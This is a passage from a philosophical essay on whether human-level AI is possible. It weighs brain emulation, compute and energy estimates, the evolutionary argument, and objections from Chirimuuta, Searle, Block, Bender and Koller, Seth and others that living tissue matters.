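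The philosopher C. H. Whiteley made the point more simply in 1962 with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone except Lucas can see that it is true and say so. This blind spot doesn't make Lucas less intelligent than his critics.

Chalmers thinks the logical argument fails too, but his reply in the 2010 paper does not depend on that. He argues there that engineers could exploit the same quantum processes, since his argument does not require AI to be a classical computer, or a computer at all. This reply keeps AGI possible, but with it he concedes that better programs on ordinary chips, the route every major AI company is taking, might never be enough.

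The logician Selmer Bringsjord raised a related objection in the symposium on Chalmers's paper. He holds that people belong to a class of systems more powerful than any Turing machine, that AI is confined to the Turing class, and that no system in the lower class can create one in the higher. Chalmers replied in 2012 that intelligence does not depend on computational class. Mice, apes and Einstein could all be Turing-class systems, and there is no sign that Einstein was near the limit for that class. Chalmers adds that even if Bringsjord were right about people, a Turing-class machine with hands could build a more powerful device out of whatever natural processes make people more powerful.

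### Connectomes and simulations

To emulate a brain cell by cell, researchers need at least its connectome, a map of which nerve cells connect to which. They cut the tissue into slices about a thousandth of the width of a hair, photograph each slice with an electron microscope, and trace every cell from one slice to the next. *The Structure of the Nervous System of the Nematode Caenorhabditis elegans* (White, Southgate and colleagues, 1986) gives the connectome of a worm a millimetre long, traced by hand. *Neuronal Wiring Diagram of an Adult Brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) gives the connectome of a fruit fly's brain, which software traced and hundreds of people helped correct.

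| Tissue | Nerve cells | Synapses (connections) | How much researchers have mapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm, whole nervous system | 302 | About 7,000 | All of it |
| Fruit fly, adult brain | About 139,000 | About 50 million | All of it |
| Mouse, one cubic millimetre of visual cortex | Part of more than 200,000 cells of all kinds | About 500 million | Nearly all of that sample, traced mostly by software |
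| Human, whole brain | About 86 billion | 10^14 to 10^15 | Fragments, the best known about one cubic millimetre |

The mouse sample comes from *Functional Connectomics Spanning Multiple Areas of Mouse Visual Cortex* (MICrONS Consortium, 2025). Before slicing the tissue, the researchers recorded the activity of about 75,000 of its nerve cells while the mouse watched videos, so they know something about what the cells did as well as how they connect. The images of the human fragment took up 1.4 million gigabytes. At that rate, images of a whole human brain would fill more than a billion one-terabyte drives.

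The connectome of the worm *C. elegans* has not been enough to emulate it. Scientists have had the worm's wiring for forty years, and volunteers in the OpenWorm project have been trying to build a working simulation since 2011, but nobody has yet simulated the living worm's full behaviour. The microscope images show where a connection is but not how strong it is, and often not whether it excites or inhibits the next cell. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Signal Propagation Atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, stimulated the worm's nerve cells one at a time and measured how the others responded, covering more than 23,000 pairs. The responses differed from those predicted from the wiring, partly because some cells also signal by releasing chemicals that drift to distant cells.

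Results from the fly are more encouraging. *A Drosophila Computational Brain Model Reveals Sensorimotor Processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) simulated more than 125,000 of its nerve cells with a very simple model, in which every cell has the same electrical properties and fires when the sum of the signals reaching it passes a threshold. When the researchers switched on the cells that taste sugar, the simulation correctly identified cells that help the fly start feeding, and experiments on living flies confirmed many of its predictions. *Connectome-Constrained Networks Predict Neural Activity Across the Fly Visual System* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) kept the wiring fixed and used machine learning to set the unknown properties of the cells, training the network to detect motion. The network's activity agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies. In this case,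 the wiring and the task together were enough to infer much of what the images don't show.

Brain maps and simulations advanced quickly in 2025 and 2026, though more in size than in faithfulness to real brains. Berg and colleagues (2025) mapped about 166,000 nerve cells in a fly's brain and nerve cord in *Sexual Dimorphism in the Complete Connectome of the Drosophila Male Central Nervous System*. In November 2025 a team led by Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute in Seattle and Tadashi Yamazaki of the University of Electro-Communications in Tokyo simulated a mouse's whole cortex, with 9 million nerve cells and 26 billion synapses, on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. One second of activity took about 32 seconds to compute. The team generated the wiring from general statistics about mouse brains, so the simulation is not a copy of any particular mouse's cortex. In March 2026 the company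 Eon Systems connected the fly simulation to a simulated body and showed it walking, grooming and feeding. Only a small set of the model's output cells steered the body, through walking controllers that engineers had made separately, so the demonstration does not show that a wiring diagram alone produces a fly's gait.

Modellers still have to decide which physical properties of the brain a simulation can leave out. In 2009, IBM researchers announced a simulation on the scale of a cat's cortex, with more than a billion simplified nerve cells, and some reporters wrote that it matched a cat's brainpower. A post in The New Atlantis that year objected that no one knew which properties could be left out. The brain may average away small errors, or small errors in each cell may add up to wildly different behaviour. The results from the fly suggest that a simulation can omit a lot, at least for simple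 reflexes, but those from the worm suggest that it cannot omit chemical signals. Neither set of results shows which details a person needs for algebra.

Several of the 2012 commentators doubted that emulation would ever get so far. Plotnitsky thought that the brain might be too complex to emulate in any reasonable time. Awret reports that the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield considers the brain non-computational and that the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen considers it inseparable from its surroundings. Chalmers answers Heylighen by proposing to simulate the body and surroundings too, or to give the machine a real body, and he notes that the argument does not require intelligence to be information processing. He answers Plotnitsky with a timetable, which he admits is not science. He expects that by 2100 people will simulate individual cells, their connections and their plasticity (the way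 connections change with experience) very well. He allows another century for whatever else matters inside the cells and in the brain's overall layout, and a century after that for the body and environment.

### How much computing a brain does

A computer that emulated a brain, or matched it by some other method, would have to be fast enough to answer in a useful time. Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, collected the evidence in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). The simplest estimate starts from the signals that cross synapses:

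synapses × signals per synapse per second × FLOP per signal = FLOP per second

A human brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. Its nerve cells fire 0.1 to 1 times per second on average, so 10^13 to 10^15 signals cross synapses each second. Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 FLOP to model the effect of each signal, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second.

Other estimates depend on how much detail the modeller keeps. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, quote 1,000 FLOP per second for a very simple model of one nerve cell and 1.2 million for a realistic electrical one. Models that divide the cell into many compartments need 1,000 to 10,000 times more than that. For 10^11 nerve cells, the totals are about 10^14, 10^17 and 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP per second. Physics also sets an upper limit. Erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10^-21 joules,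 so a brain that runs on 20 watts can't erase more than about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. Weighing all this, Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP per second is enough to do what the brain does, and gave less than a 10 percent chance that it takes more than 10^21.

Nvidia's B200, a chip that AI companies use in large numbers, performs about 2 × 10^15 operations per second at the low precision that neural networks tolerate. By Carlsmith's central estimate, one chip does about as much calculation as two brains, but at the top of his synapse range it would take fifty chips to match one brain. Memory is a tighter limit. At one byte per synapse, a brain's connections would fill between 100,000 and a million gigabytes, and each chip holds a little under 200, so storing them would take at least five hundred chips. Each chip also draws about fifty times the brain's power. Hardware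 on this scale is expensive, but a large company can easily afford it. This largely answers the worry that a machine as capable as a brain would be too slow or use too much power to be practical, provided the true figure is not near the top of Carlsmith's range.

A computer as powerful as the brain would still need software that makes it intelligent. A chip performs as many operations per second on an untrained network as on a trained one. Carlsmith made his estimate conditional on the computer having the right software, which he said may be very hard to create, and Chalmers called software, not hardware, the biggest bottleneck on the path to AI. Experience supports them. At 10^15 FLOP per second, a person does about 10^24 FLOP of thinking by the age of thirty. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used roughly twenty times as much, about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, to train GPT-4, the language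 model it released in 2023. GPT-4 knew far more than any thirty-year-old but still could not do most people's jobs, and the reason was not a lack of computation.

### The argument from evolution

Chalmers's other argument for human-level AI starts from evolution, which produced human-level intelligence without foresight, by variation and selection. People have foresight, so they should be able to produce it too, and much faster. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared this with heavier-than-air flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before people managed it. Chalmers specifies in the premise that evolution produced intelligence "mechanically and nonmiraculously", so a critic must claim that it depended on supernatural help, an unrepeatable history or extraordinary luck.

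Unlike emulation, this route does not require anyone to understand or copy a brain. Similarly, breeders improved wheat for thousands of years without knowing what a gene was. The AI researcher Igor Aleksander objected that designing a machine more intelligent than people would require complete knowledge of the human mind. Chalmers replies that artificial evolution and machine learning can produce systems that work quite differently from people.

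Shulman and Bostrom separate two versions of the argument. In the first, evolution's success shows that the problem is not extremely hard, so engineers will probably solve it by some method. This also requires an assumption about how good engineers are at finding methods, which evolution's success doesn't establish. In the second, engineers would rerun evolution on computers, a proposal specific enough that we can estimate how much computing power it would take.

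They start with insects, of which about 10^19 are alive at any time. If each has as many nerve cells as a fruit fly, about 10^5, the total is 10^24, and they multiply by ten to cover all other animals. Nervous systems are less than a billion years old. To squeeze a billion years into one year of computing with the very simple model of a nerve cell, a computer would need

10^25 nerve cells × 10^9 × 10^3 FLOP per second = 10^37 FLOP per second

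Their estimates range from 10^31 to 10^44, depending on how detailed the model is. The computation per cell that they list puts the low end nearer 10^34, which strengthens their point. The fastest supercomputer of the time managed 10^16, and at the rate of progress then, a tenfold gain every 6.7 years, a century would add a factor of only 10^15. Even the low end is still far off. A cluster of 100,000 B200 chips would deliver about 2 × 10^20, one fifty-billionth of 10^31.

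Engineers wouldn't have to repeat evolution's waste, however. Much of natural selection acts on traits unrelated to intelligence, such as immune systems. It also keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and it often selects against intelligence because brains use a lot of energy and mature slowly. Engineers could select for reasoning alone, in a simplified artificial world. Shulman and Bostrom can't say how much this would save; it might be 5, 10 or 25 powers of ten. They doubt it would be enough to make rerunning evolution practical.

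Gradient descent, the method AI companies use to train neural networks, needs far less computation than rerunning evolution would. An early death shows only that one combination of genes failed, whereas gradient descent calculates which way to adjust each of a network's billions of weights after every batch of text. Evolution also had less to find than the size of the brain suggests. The human genome has about three billion base pairs at two bits each, which is under a gigabyte. That is far too small to specify the brain's 10^14 synapses individually, so experience must set most of them. The size of the genome somewhat understates what evolution had to find, because a genome works only inside a living cell, which also took billions of years to evolve. Even so, an estimate of the computation needed to rerun evolution describes about the least efficient method available.

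### Could intelligence have been a fluke?

Both versions of the argument assume that producing intelligence was not exceedingly hard for evolution, and Shulman and Bostrom spend most of their paper on this assumption. Even if intelligence evolved on only one in 10^1000 planets with life, the inhabitants of that planet would look back and find that evolution had produced them, just as they would if it evolved on nearly every such planet. Because of this observation selection effect, the fact that we evolved does not show that intelligence evolves easily.

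How much people can learn from their own existence is a disputed question in probability. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate it with a fair coin. God creates ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails, and one of them finds that her room number is ten or lower. Under the self-sampling assumption, she should reason as if she were chosen at random from everyone who exists. She was certain to have a low number if the coin landed heads and had only a 1 in 100 chance if it landed tails, so heads is a hundred times more likely. Under the self-indication assumption, her existence also favours hypotheses with more people, so before she looked at her number, tails was a hundred times more likely than heads. The two factors cancel, and she should think heads and tails are equally likely.

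The two assumptions give very different answers about evolution. Under self-indication, a universe where intelligence evolves easily has up to 10^1000 times as many planets like ours, so people should be almost certain that they live in one. The evolutionary argument then looks secure. But by the same rule, anyone who gives any chance at all to there being infinitely many observers like us must be certain that there are, so few people will want to use it to settle a question about biology.

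Under self-sampling, the fact that we evolved is not evidence either way about how hard intelligence is to evolve, so the evidence has to come from the details of evolution. Traits that evolved outside the human line are useful because no selection effect required them to appear. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses have evolved memory, visual communication and tool use. Crows and elephants have done much the same along separate lines, so the step from simple nerves to fairly clever brains can't be a rare fluke. Octopuses and crows were weak evidence that minds do not depend on their material, but they are much better evidence on this point.

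These animals do not show that evolution was likely to produce nerve cells or human-level intelligence. They all inherited nerve cells from the same ancestor, and those cells may have arisen by luck. No other lineage has reached human ability, although humans may have prevented this by taking over the niche and wiping out their closest relatives. An octopus's intelligence may also be of a kind that does not extend to human-level thought, just as a chess program's method does not extend to conversation.

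The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that intelligence is probably rare, because it appeared late in the period during which the Earth can support life. If it typically took far less time to evolve, it should have appeared earlier, and there is no reason to expect the typical time to match the lifetime of a star. Similar reasoning limits how rare it can be. Suppose evolution had to pass several "hard steps", each of which would normally take longer than the planet stays habitable. On the few planets where all of them happen in time, the steps tend to be spaced fairly evenly, and the habitable time left after the last one is about as long as the gap between two steps. The Earth has roughly one billion habitable years left out of 5.5 billion, which suggests a handful of hard steps rather than hundreds. The economist Robin Hanson calculated that with seven hard steps, intelligence would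 have appeared as early as it did on Earth on only 21 percent of the planets where it evolved. The model also makes it very unlikely that more than one hard step happened in the six million years since people and chimpanzees had a common ancestor.

This is useful to engineers because it suggests which difficulties they can avoid. If the hard steps came before nervous systems, in the origin of life or of complex cells, engineers don't have to repeat them to build an intelligent computer. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the self-sampling evidence gives the evolutionary argument perhaps moderate support, but acknowledge that the hard-step model misses some cases, such as an early nerve cell design that spreads everywhere and can never be built up into intelligence.

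Because of the selection effect, Chalmers now gives the evolutionary argument a secondary role and relies mainly on emulation, though he still counts the octopus as evidence in its favor and finds the self-indication assumption fairly plausible. Prinz used reasoning about observers against Chalmers's whole case. If superintelligence is likely, he argues, its owners will run vast numbers of simulated worlds, so we are probably living in one of them and the singularity has already happened. Our creators would then probably destroy us before we built a rival. Chalmers answers that most simulations would run unwatched, by the million, to gather statistics, and that their makers would have little to fear from them. Even if Prinz were right that something will stop people from building superintelligence, they could still have the capacity to build it.

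The argument from evolution is also limited because every intelligent thing that natural selection has produced is made of living cells. Even if evidence from other planets showed that intelligence evolves easily, a critic who thinks living tissue does something silicon cannot could still deny that anyone will find intelligence by searching through programs.

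## The case that living tissue matters

People who say that living tissue matters may mean that no machine without it will ever perform as well as a person, or that such a machine could perform as well but would understand and feel nothing. Only the first claim contradicts premise 2, but philosophers have spent far more effort on the second.

### Chirimuuta's argument from thrift

The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta makes the most careful case that performance depends on living cells. She thinks the dispute over medium independence, in the sense that Haugeland and Piccinini gave the term, has become empty because it concerns only what is possible in principle. Brass cogs and silicon can compute the same functions, but nobody could build a Babbage machine big and fast enough to run Microsoft Word. Chirimuuta therefore defines a more demanding property. The functions of a system are practically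 medium independent if and only if

1. there is a formal description of the system that people could feasibly implement in a fundamentally different material, and
2. this description is rich enough to account for all the functional capacities that researchers have found in the system.

"Feasibly" means within a reasonable estimate of the resources available to people, without unrealistic new technology. Silicon and living cells count as fundamentally different materials, but two metals do not.

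It is hard for a description of the brain to be simple enough to run on a computer and still leave out nothing important. Artificial neural networks run on silicon, but they leave out the brain's chemistry and reproduce only some of its abilities. A description that tracked every molecule might account for all the abilities, but no computer could run it on a useful scale. Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, points out that simulating two proteins interacting for less than a thousandth of a second takes a massive amount of computation. A brain could be practically medium independent only if some description between these two in detail met both conditions.

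Chirimuuta doubts that such a description exists, and her argument starts from the energy needed to send signals. Suppose someone signals with one arm. If only "up" and "down" count, each position of the arm carries one bit. If the receiver can tell sixteen angles apart, each position carries four bits and the arm uses no more energy. But the sixteen-angle code relies on the arm's ability to stop at any angle, so it wouldn't work with a lamp that is either on or off. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar found a similar trade-off in electronics in 1998. Analog circuits use the physical behaviour of their parts directly and can in principle compute with far less energy and fewer parts than digital circuits, but digital circuits handle noise much better.

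Brains evolved under tight limits on energy. The human brain uses about 20 percent of the body's energy at rest, and every extra nerve cell requires more food. The neuroscientists Peter Sterling and Simon Laughlin argue that brains do most of their signalling with local chemical reactions, which use little energy, and keep electrical impulses, which use more, for messages that must travel far or arrive at a precise moment. If the fine physical details of brain tissue made no difference to thinking, the brain would be wasting most of the signalling capacity of its material. Chirimuuta argues that such a wasteful brain could not have evolved, so the details must matter and no simple description will capture everything a brain does.

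Engineers accept the waste in digital computers because it lets them load a new program without rebuilding the hardware. For example, they spend money on fans so that heat does not disturb the voltages that stand for 0 and 1.

Cao gives examples of what a simple description leaves out. Nitric oxide, a gas that nerve cells use as a signal, passes straight through cell membranes and does not need a synapse. ATP, the molecule that cells use as fuel, also carries signals between nerve cells and astrocytes, support cells that do not fire impulses. Astrocytes directly control some behaviour in fruit flies, including the startle response. Cao concludes that evolution has tangled the brain's metabolism together with its information processing, so few other materials could do everything brain tissue does.

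An experiment on computer chips supports the idea that selection uses whatever the material offers. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth describes how Adrian Thompson used artificial selection in the 1990s to configure chips with rewirable circuits. Thompson selected only for performance, and this produced circuits tied to one piece of silicon. Some worked only because of where their parts lay in relation to the chip's power supply, and others depended on the temperature of the room.

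But one of Thompson's tasks was to tell a high tone from a low one, and an electronics student can build a circuit that does this in a warm room or a cold one, though it may need more parts. Thompson's solution depended on its medium, but the task can be done in other media. Similarly, the brain may depend on living tissue to work as it does, while the things people do with it may be possible in other media.

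### How far the argument reaches

Chirimuuta concludes that "human-like AGI" is not feasible on digital hardware. By this she means an AI that has the whole integrated set of human capacities, including consciousness and understanding, and gets them by approximating the brain's algorithms. She sees synthetic biology as the only feasible route, but considers it technically unrealistic at present. She does not rule out that artificial networks will have, or already have, "an alien form of information processing" that people may want to call intelligence.

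This exception is large because a machine that did everything people do, by methods no brain uses, would be AGI in the sense meant by most people who worry about it. Even if Chirimuuta is entirely right, premise 2 still holds for performance, and the argument weakens only the plan to build AI by emulating a brain.

Her case against emulation is also open to doubt. A brain has to be robust as well as efficient. It keeps working through a fever, while cells die and the body replaces its molecules, which would be hard if thinking depended on every detail. Chirimuuta herself made a related point in 2018, in a passage Cao quotes, that living things keep their functions steady under constant disturbance. The patterns that matter may therefore be like the spiral of a tornado, which lasts while the air in it changes. If so, an intermediate description might be enough after all.

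A more basic problem is that "far less efficient" does not imply "not feasible". Showing that a model of the brain's chemistry is infeasible would require an estimate of how much computing it needs, which Chirimuuta lists as work still to do. Without that estimate, she says, nobody can tell whether the obstacle is only the energy available today or a demand for resources on a cosmic scale.

Cao points out that the process of finding an answer may need a particular material even though the answer does not. But AGI needs only one process that works, and Cao's doubts concern the full set of states and processes that make up an animal's mental life. She is "agnostic, or even optimistic" about specific abilities under restricted conditions.

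### The energy cost of a task

In 2022 the philosopher Paul Thagard based his case against substrate independence on energy, and Chirimuuta builds on his work. He argued that all real information processing depends on energy, that energy use depends on the material, and therefore that information processing depends on the material. This is not a strict deduction, as he admitted, but it does show that the material affects how fast and how efficiently a system can think, as the difference between an abacus and a transistor circuit illustrates. Thagard quoted an estimate that an artificial network the size of a human brain would need half a gigawatt on ordinary computers, about the output of a nuclear power station. The five hundred B200 chips that could hold a brain's connections would draw about half a megawatt, a thousandth of that. Thagard concluded that no one can simply assume that human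 thought will transfer to computers, though he did not think that energy makes AI impossible.

Chirimuuta quotes a starker comparison, between a brain running on about 17 watts and a large computing cluster running on about 2 megawatts. The neuroscientists she quotes describe the cluster's power use as up to six orders of magnitude higher, but the ratio is about 118,000, or five orders of magnitude. The comparison is also between one brain and a machine that may be serving a whole city, so comparing the energy used for each task would be fairer.

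Cooper Elsworth and colleagues at Google reported in August 2025 that the median text prompt to the company's Gemini apps used 0.24 watt-hours, including idle machines and the overhead of the data centre. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had given 0.34 watt-hours for an average ChatGPT query that June. A 17-watt brain uses 0.24 watt-hours in

0.24 Wh ÷ 17 W = 0.0141 hours, or about 51 seconds.

So the machine uses less energy than a person's brain if the person would need more than 51 seconds to produce an equally good answer. The brain of someone who takes ten minutes to draft a letter uses 2.8 watt-hours, nearly twelve times the energy of the median prompt. A cluster that draws 2 megawatts could answer about 8.3 million such prompts an hour. The brains of 118,000 people together use the same power, and each person would have to answer about seventy prompts an hour to match the cluster.

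| Use of energy | Amount | How long a 17-watt brain could run on it |
|---|---|---|
| Median Gemini text prompt, 2025 | 0.24 Wh | 51 seconds |
| Average ChatGPT query, 2025 | 0.34 Wh | 72 seconds |
| A job that takes as much computation as 1,000 median Gemini prompts | 240 Wh | 14 hours |
| Training GPT-4, by one estimate | 50 GWh | About 336,000 years |

Both figures for a single prompt come from companies with an interest in low numbers, and many of the prompts are probably trivial. Models that work through long chains of reasoning, or run for hours as agents, use far more energy. If a programming job used as much energy as a thousand median prompts, the machine would use less than the brain only on work that takes a person more than fourteen hours. But the brain can't work without a body, and the whole body, brain included, uses about 100 watts. Compared with a whole person, the machine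 would use less energy on work that takes the person more than about two and a half hours.

Brains use much less energy to learn. A person's brain uses about 4.5 megawatt-hours by the age of thirty. MIT Technology Review (2025) put the training of GPT-4 at 50 gigawatt-hours, enough to run about 11,000 brains to that age. But a company trains a model once and then copies it. ChatGPT's users were sending about 2.5 billion prompts a day in mid-2025. If a model that took 50 gigawatt-hours to train served a year of that traffic, training would add only about 0.05 watt-hours to each prompt.

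These numbers don't support the idea that silicon is too wasteful for the work people do, at least on tasks it can already handle. They don't measure how much energy a machine would use on tasks that no machine can yet do. An ability that depended on the chemistry of the brain might take a great deal of energy to reproduce. Chirimuuta's argument leaves that possibility open, so her objection is as much a reason to doubt premise 3, that progress will reach human level, as premise 2.

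### Searle's room and Block's table

John Searle's Chinese room, the most famous argument that machines cannot understand, starts from the assumption that they can perform perfectly. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle imagined himself locked alone in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rule book in English. People outside push questions in Chinese under the door. He can't read them, but the book tells him which characters to send out, and his answers could pass for a native speaker's. He is running a program, yet he understands no Chinese. Searle argued that a computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so the program cannot be enough for understanding. Programs handle symbols by their shape, he argued, and shape alone does not give symbols meaning.

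According to the systems reply, Searle is only one part of the room, and the whole system of man, book and characters understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the book and work outdoors. He would then be the whole system and still not understand Chinese. His critics say that two systems would then share one head, and that the English speaker would have no access to what the Chinese speaker knows. Their reply seems to block Searle's inference, because his failure to understand Chinese does not show that the larger system fails to understand it. But it gives no reason to think the system does understand.

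The robot reply puts the program in a robot with cameras and limbs, so that the symbol for a hamburger has some connection with hamburgers. Searle answered that the camera's signals would reach him in the room as more symbols he couldn't read. He also pointed out that anyone who makes this reply has conceded that handling symbols is not enough for understanding.

Much of the appeal of Searle's Chinese room argument comes from picturing a man with a book. A standard language model with a trillion weights does about a trillion multiplications for every word. At one multiplication a second, Searle would need over 30,000 years to produce one word of Chinese. People's intuitions about what such a process could understand are unlikely to be reliable.

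The argument cannot show that a machine will fail at any task, because Searle stipulated that the answers are as good as a native speaker's. He also accepted premise 1. He thought that the brain is a machine and that an artefact with the same causal powers could think, but he denied computationalism.

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block argued that behaviour is not enough for intelligence. He imagined a machine whose programmers have listed every sensible conversation that could take place in a given length of time. Whatever the interrogator types, the machine finds a conversation on its list that begins the same way and prints the next line. It would pass Turing's test, but Block said it has the intelligence of a toaster. If he is right, whether a system is intelligent depends partly on how it produces its answers.

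No one could build Block's lookup table. If a conversation runs to a thousand words with ten sensible choices for each word, the table needs 10^1000 entries, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Block's argument requires only that the table be logically possible, so this does not refute it. But Cao thinks functionalists can deny that the table has a mind, because nothing that obeys the laws of nature could work that way and behave as people do. Any machine that does hold a conversation has to produce sensible replies to questions its makers never listed. It must have some more compact way of finding answers, which is a good part of what people mean by intelligence.

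Chalmers's definition counts Block's lookup table as intelligent. Readers who dislike that result can reserve the word "intelligent" for systems that work in some better way, but that would not change what the table could do.

### Form and meaning

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue that a system that learns only from the form of a language, its marks and sounds, has no way to learn meaning. They define meaning as the relation between form and what speakers intend to communicate. Unlike Searle's argument, theirs also predicts that such a system will perform poorly.

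In their illustration, two people on separate desert islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus that has never seen anything on land taps the cable and becomes expert at predicting what each person will reply. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one of them. Small talk about the weather goes well. Then the person at the other end reports that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, and the octopus has nothing useful to send.

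When Bender and Koller gave the bear question to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, its answers were useless. Chatbots now give sensible advice about bears and sticks. One reason is that modern models are trained on a large part of everything ever written, including plenty about bears, while the octopus had only heard two people chat. Text by people who know the world evidently contains more information about how to act in it than the story suggests. Bender has not changed her view of the models. In *The AI Con* (2025), she and the sociologist Alex Hanna describe chatbots as machines that extrude synthetic text. Good advice about bears doesn't refute that description, since Bender's claim about meaning concerns intentions, and a model could give good advice without having any.

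Bender and Koller's objection is to a method of training and has nothing to do with living tissue, so it bears on premise 3. They allow that a system might learn some meaning if its training data included more than form, and companies now train models on images and on the results of running the programs the models write.

### Replacing a brain one cell at a time

The best-known argument that silicon could have experiences is a thought experiment about gradually replacing a brain with chips. Zenon Pylyshyn described a version in 1980, and Chalmers developed it in 1995. Surgeons replace one of a woman's nerve cells with a chip that gives the same output as the cell for every input. The rest of her brain receives the same signals as before, so she behaves as before. They replace the other cells one by one until her whole brain is silicon, and throughout she says that she sees red and feels pain.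 If experience requires living cells, hers must have either vanished when the surgeons replaced a single cell or faded while she went on describing vivid colours. Chalmers finds both possibilities hard to believe and concludes that the silicon brain is conscious.

Block objects that the argument assumes what it is meant to prove. Someone who thinks experience depends on biology already expects it to fade, and will not find this strange. Seth adds that the person whose experience fades need not notice the loss, since her experience can change without her experiencing the change.

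Other critics deny that the chips could ever be made. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith argued in 2016 that metabolism, electromagnetic fields and fine differences in timing all influence what nerve cells do, so silicon parts would change how the brain works and how the person behaves. Cao makes the same case with nitric oxide. A chip replacing one cell would have to release the gas and also detect it at an enormous number of places. She also counts a cell's changes to itself as part of its output, because they affect how it responds later.

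Chalmers's argument assumes that the chips preserve behaviour, so it is not evidence that silicon could match human performance. Godfrey-Smith's and Cao's objections do bear on performance. Like Chirimuuta's argument, they make it less likely that engineers can copy a brain part by part, but an engineer who wanted only the woman's skill at algebra would not need a copy.

### Seth's biological naturalism

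Seth defends biological naturalism, the view that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He separates consciousness from intelligence. He argues that consciousness is unlikely to come from digital computation, but says he is not trying to prove that a conscious artefact is impossible. Such an artefact may only have to be more like a living thing than today's computers are.

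Part of Seth's case resembles Chirimuuta's, but it concerns consciousness rather than performance. He borrows the idea of mortal computation from the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. Ordinary software is immortal in the sense that it outlasts any particular machine and gives the same result on the next one. This requires constant error correction, which takes energy, to keep every 1 a 1 and every 0 a 0. Brains use so little energy that Seth doubts they do this. If brains compute at all, their computations are probably tied to the tissue that performs them and end when it dies. Seth also finds no sharp line in the brain like the one between software and hardware. Some nerve impulses, for example, seem to protect cells from a build-up of damaging chemicals as well as carry signals.

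His critics disagree with him from several directions:

- Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, welcomes the biological approach. He thinks Seth probably took a wrong turn in tying it to predictive processing, the theory that the brain works by predicting its inputs and correcting its errors.
- Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, notes that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living systems. If so, engineers might be able to build them into something that is not alive.
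- According to *Diverse Intelligence*, a preprint, the variety of hybrids between evolved and engineered materials makes it very unlikely that anyone can set convincing limits on what could be conscious.
- *Steam-engine naturalism*, also a preprint, rejects Seth's view as an attempt to refute the possibility of artificial consciousness, which is stronger than what he claims.

Searle liked to say that a simulated storm leaves no one wet, and Thagard used much the same comparison to argue that simulated thinking need not be conscious. One participant in the online discussion of *Contra Anil Seth on AI consciousness* answers that a simulated calculator really does add. These examples cannot settle whether consciousness is more like rain or more like addition. There is less doubt about many abilities that matter to AGI, since a valid proof produced by a simulated mathematician would still be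 a valid proof.

Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, sort fourteen objections to digital consciousness by strength. According to some, computation is not what makes a system conscious, which leaves open whether a digital machine could be conscious anyway. According to others, the right structure would be very hard to achieve on digital hardware, and according to the strongest, it is impossible. People often mistake an argument of one strength for one of another. For example, showing that consciousness requires more than computation does not show that computers lack it.

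Biological naturalists also disagree about whether the missing ingredient would affect behaviour. In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel distinguishes two versions of the view and finds neither entirely compelling. On the first, computers can't reach some type or degree of sophistication in function or behaviour that consciousness requires. This could threaten AGI if human-level performance requires the same sophistication. On the second, a computer could reach any level of sophistication and still lack consciousness because of what it is made of, which is no threat to AGI.

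In *Position* (2026), the machine-learning researcher Erik Bekkers and the philosopher Anna Ciaunica hold that only a living, self-maintaining body can be a subject of experience. They imagine an AI that mimics human emotion perfectly and begs people not to unplug it. If there were only enough power for the AI or a premature baby's incubator, they hold that people should unplug the AI. Their argument does not require the AI to be worse than a person at any task.

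### What experts expect of digital minds

For *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Lucius Caviola and Bradford Saad surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025 about digital minds, meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience. The median estimate was a 90 percent chance that such systems are possible in principle, and a 20 percent chance that one would exist by 2030, rising to 50 percent by 2050 and 65 percent by 2100. Participants thought that brain simulations were the most likely kind of system to be capable of experience in principle, but that the first digital mind would probably come from machine learning.

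The sample makes these numbers hard to interpret. Of the participants, 18 did research on digital minds, 18 worked on AI research or policy, 7 were professional forecasters, 20 were philosophers, cognitive scientists or other academics, and 4 claimed no specific expertise. Caviola and Saad found many of them through groups and networks already concerned with the subject, and they warn that people who consider digital minds likely or important are probably overrepresented. Biological naturalists who reject the idea of digital minds have less reason to join such networks. In a broader survey that Caviola also worked on, AI researchers and the American public both gave a median date of 2050 for a 50% chance of AI with subjective experience, which suggests that the sample did not distort the date very much.

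The 90 percent figure is an opinion about subjective experience, so it is at best indirect evidence about AGI. People who think silicon could support consciousness usually think it could support intelligence too, but many people who reject machine consciousness still expect machines to outperform humans.

### Whether lack of a mind makes a machine safe

Searle thought his argument did bear on risk. Reviewing a book on superintelligence in 2014, he wrote that computers have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency" of their own. Since they want nothing, he argued, there is no reason to fear that they will turn on people out of malice.

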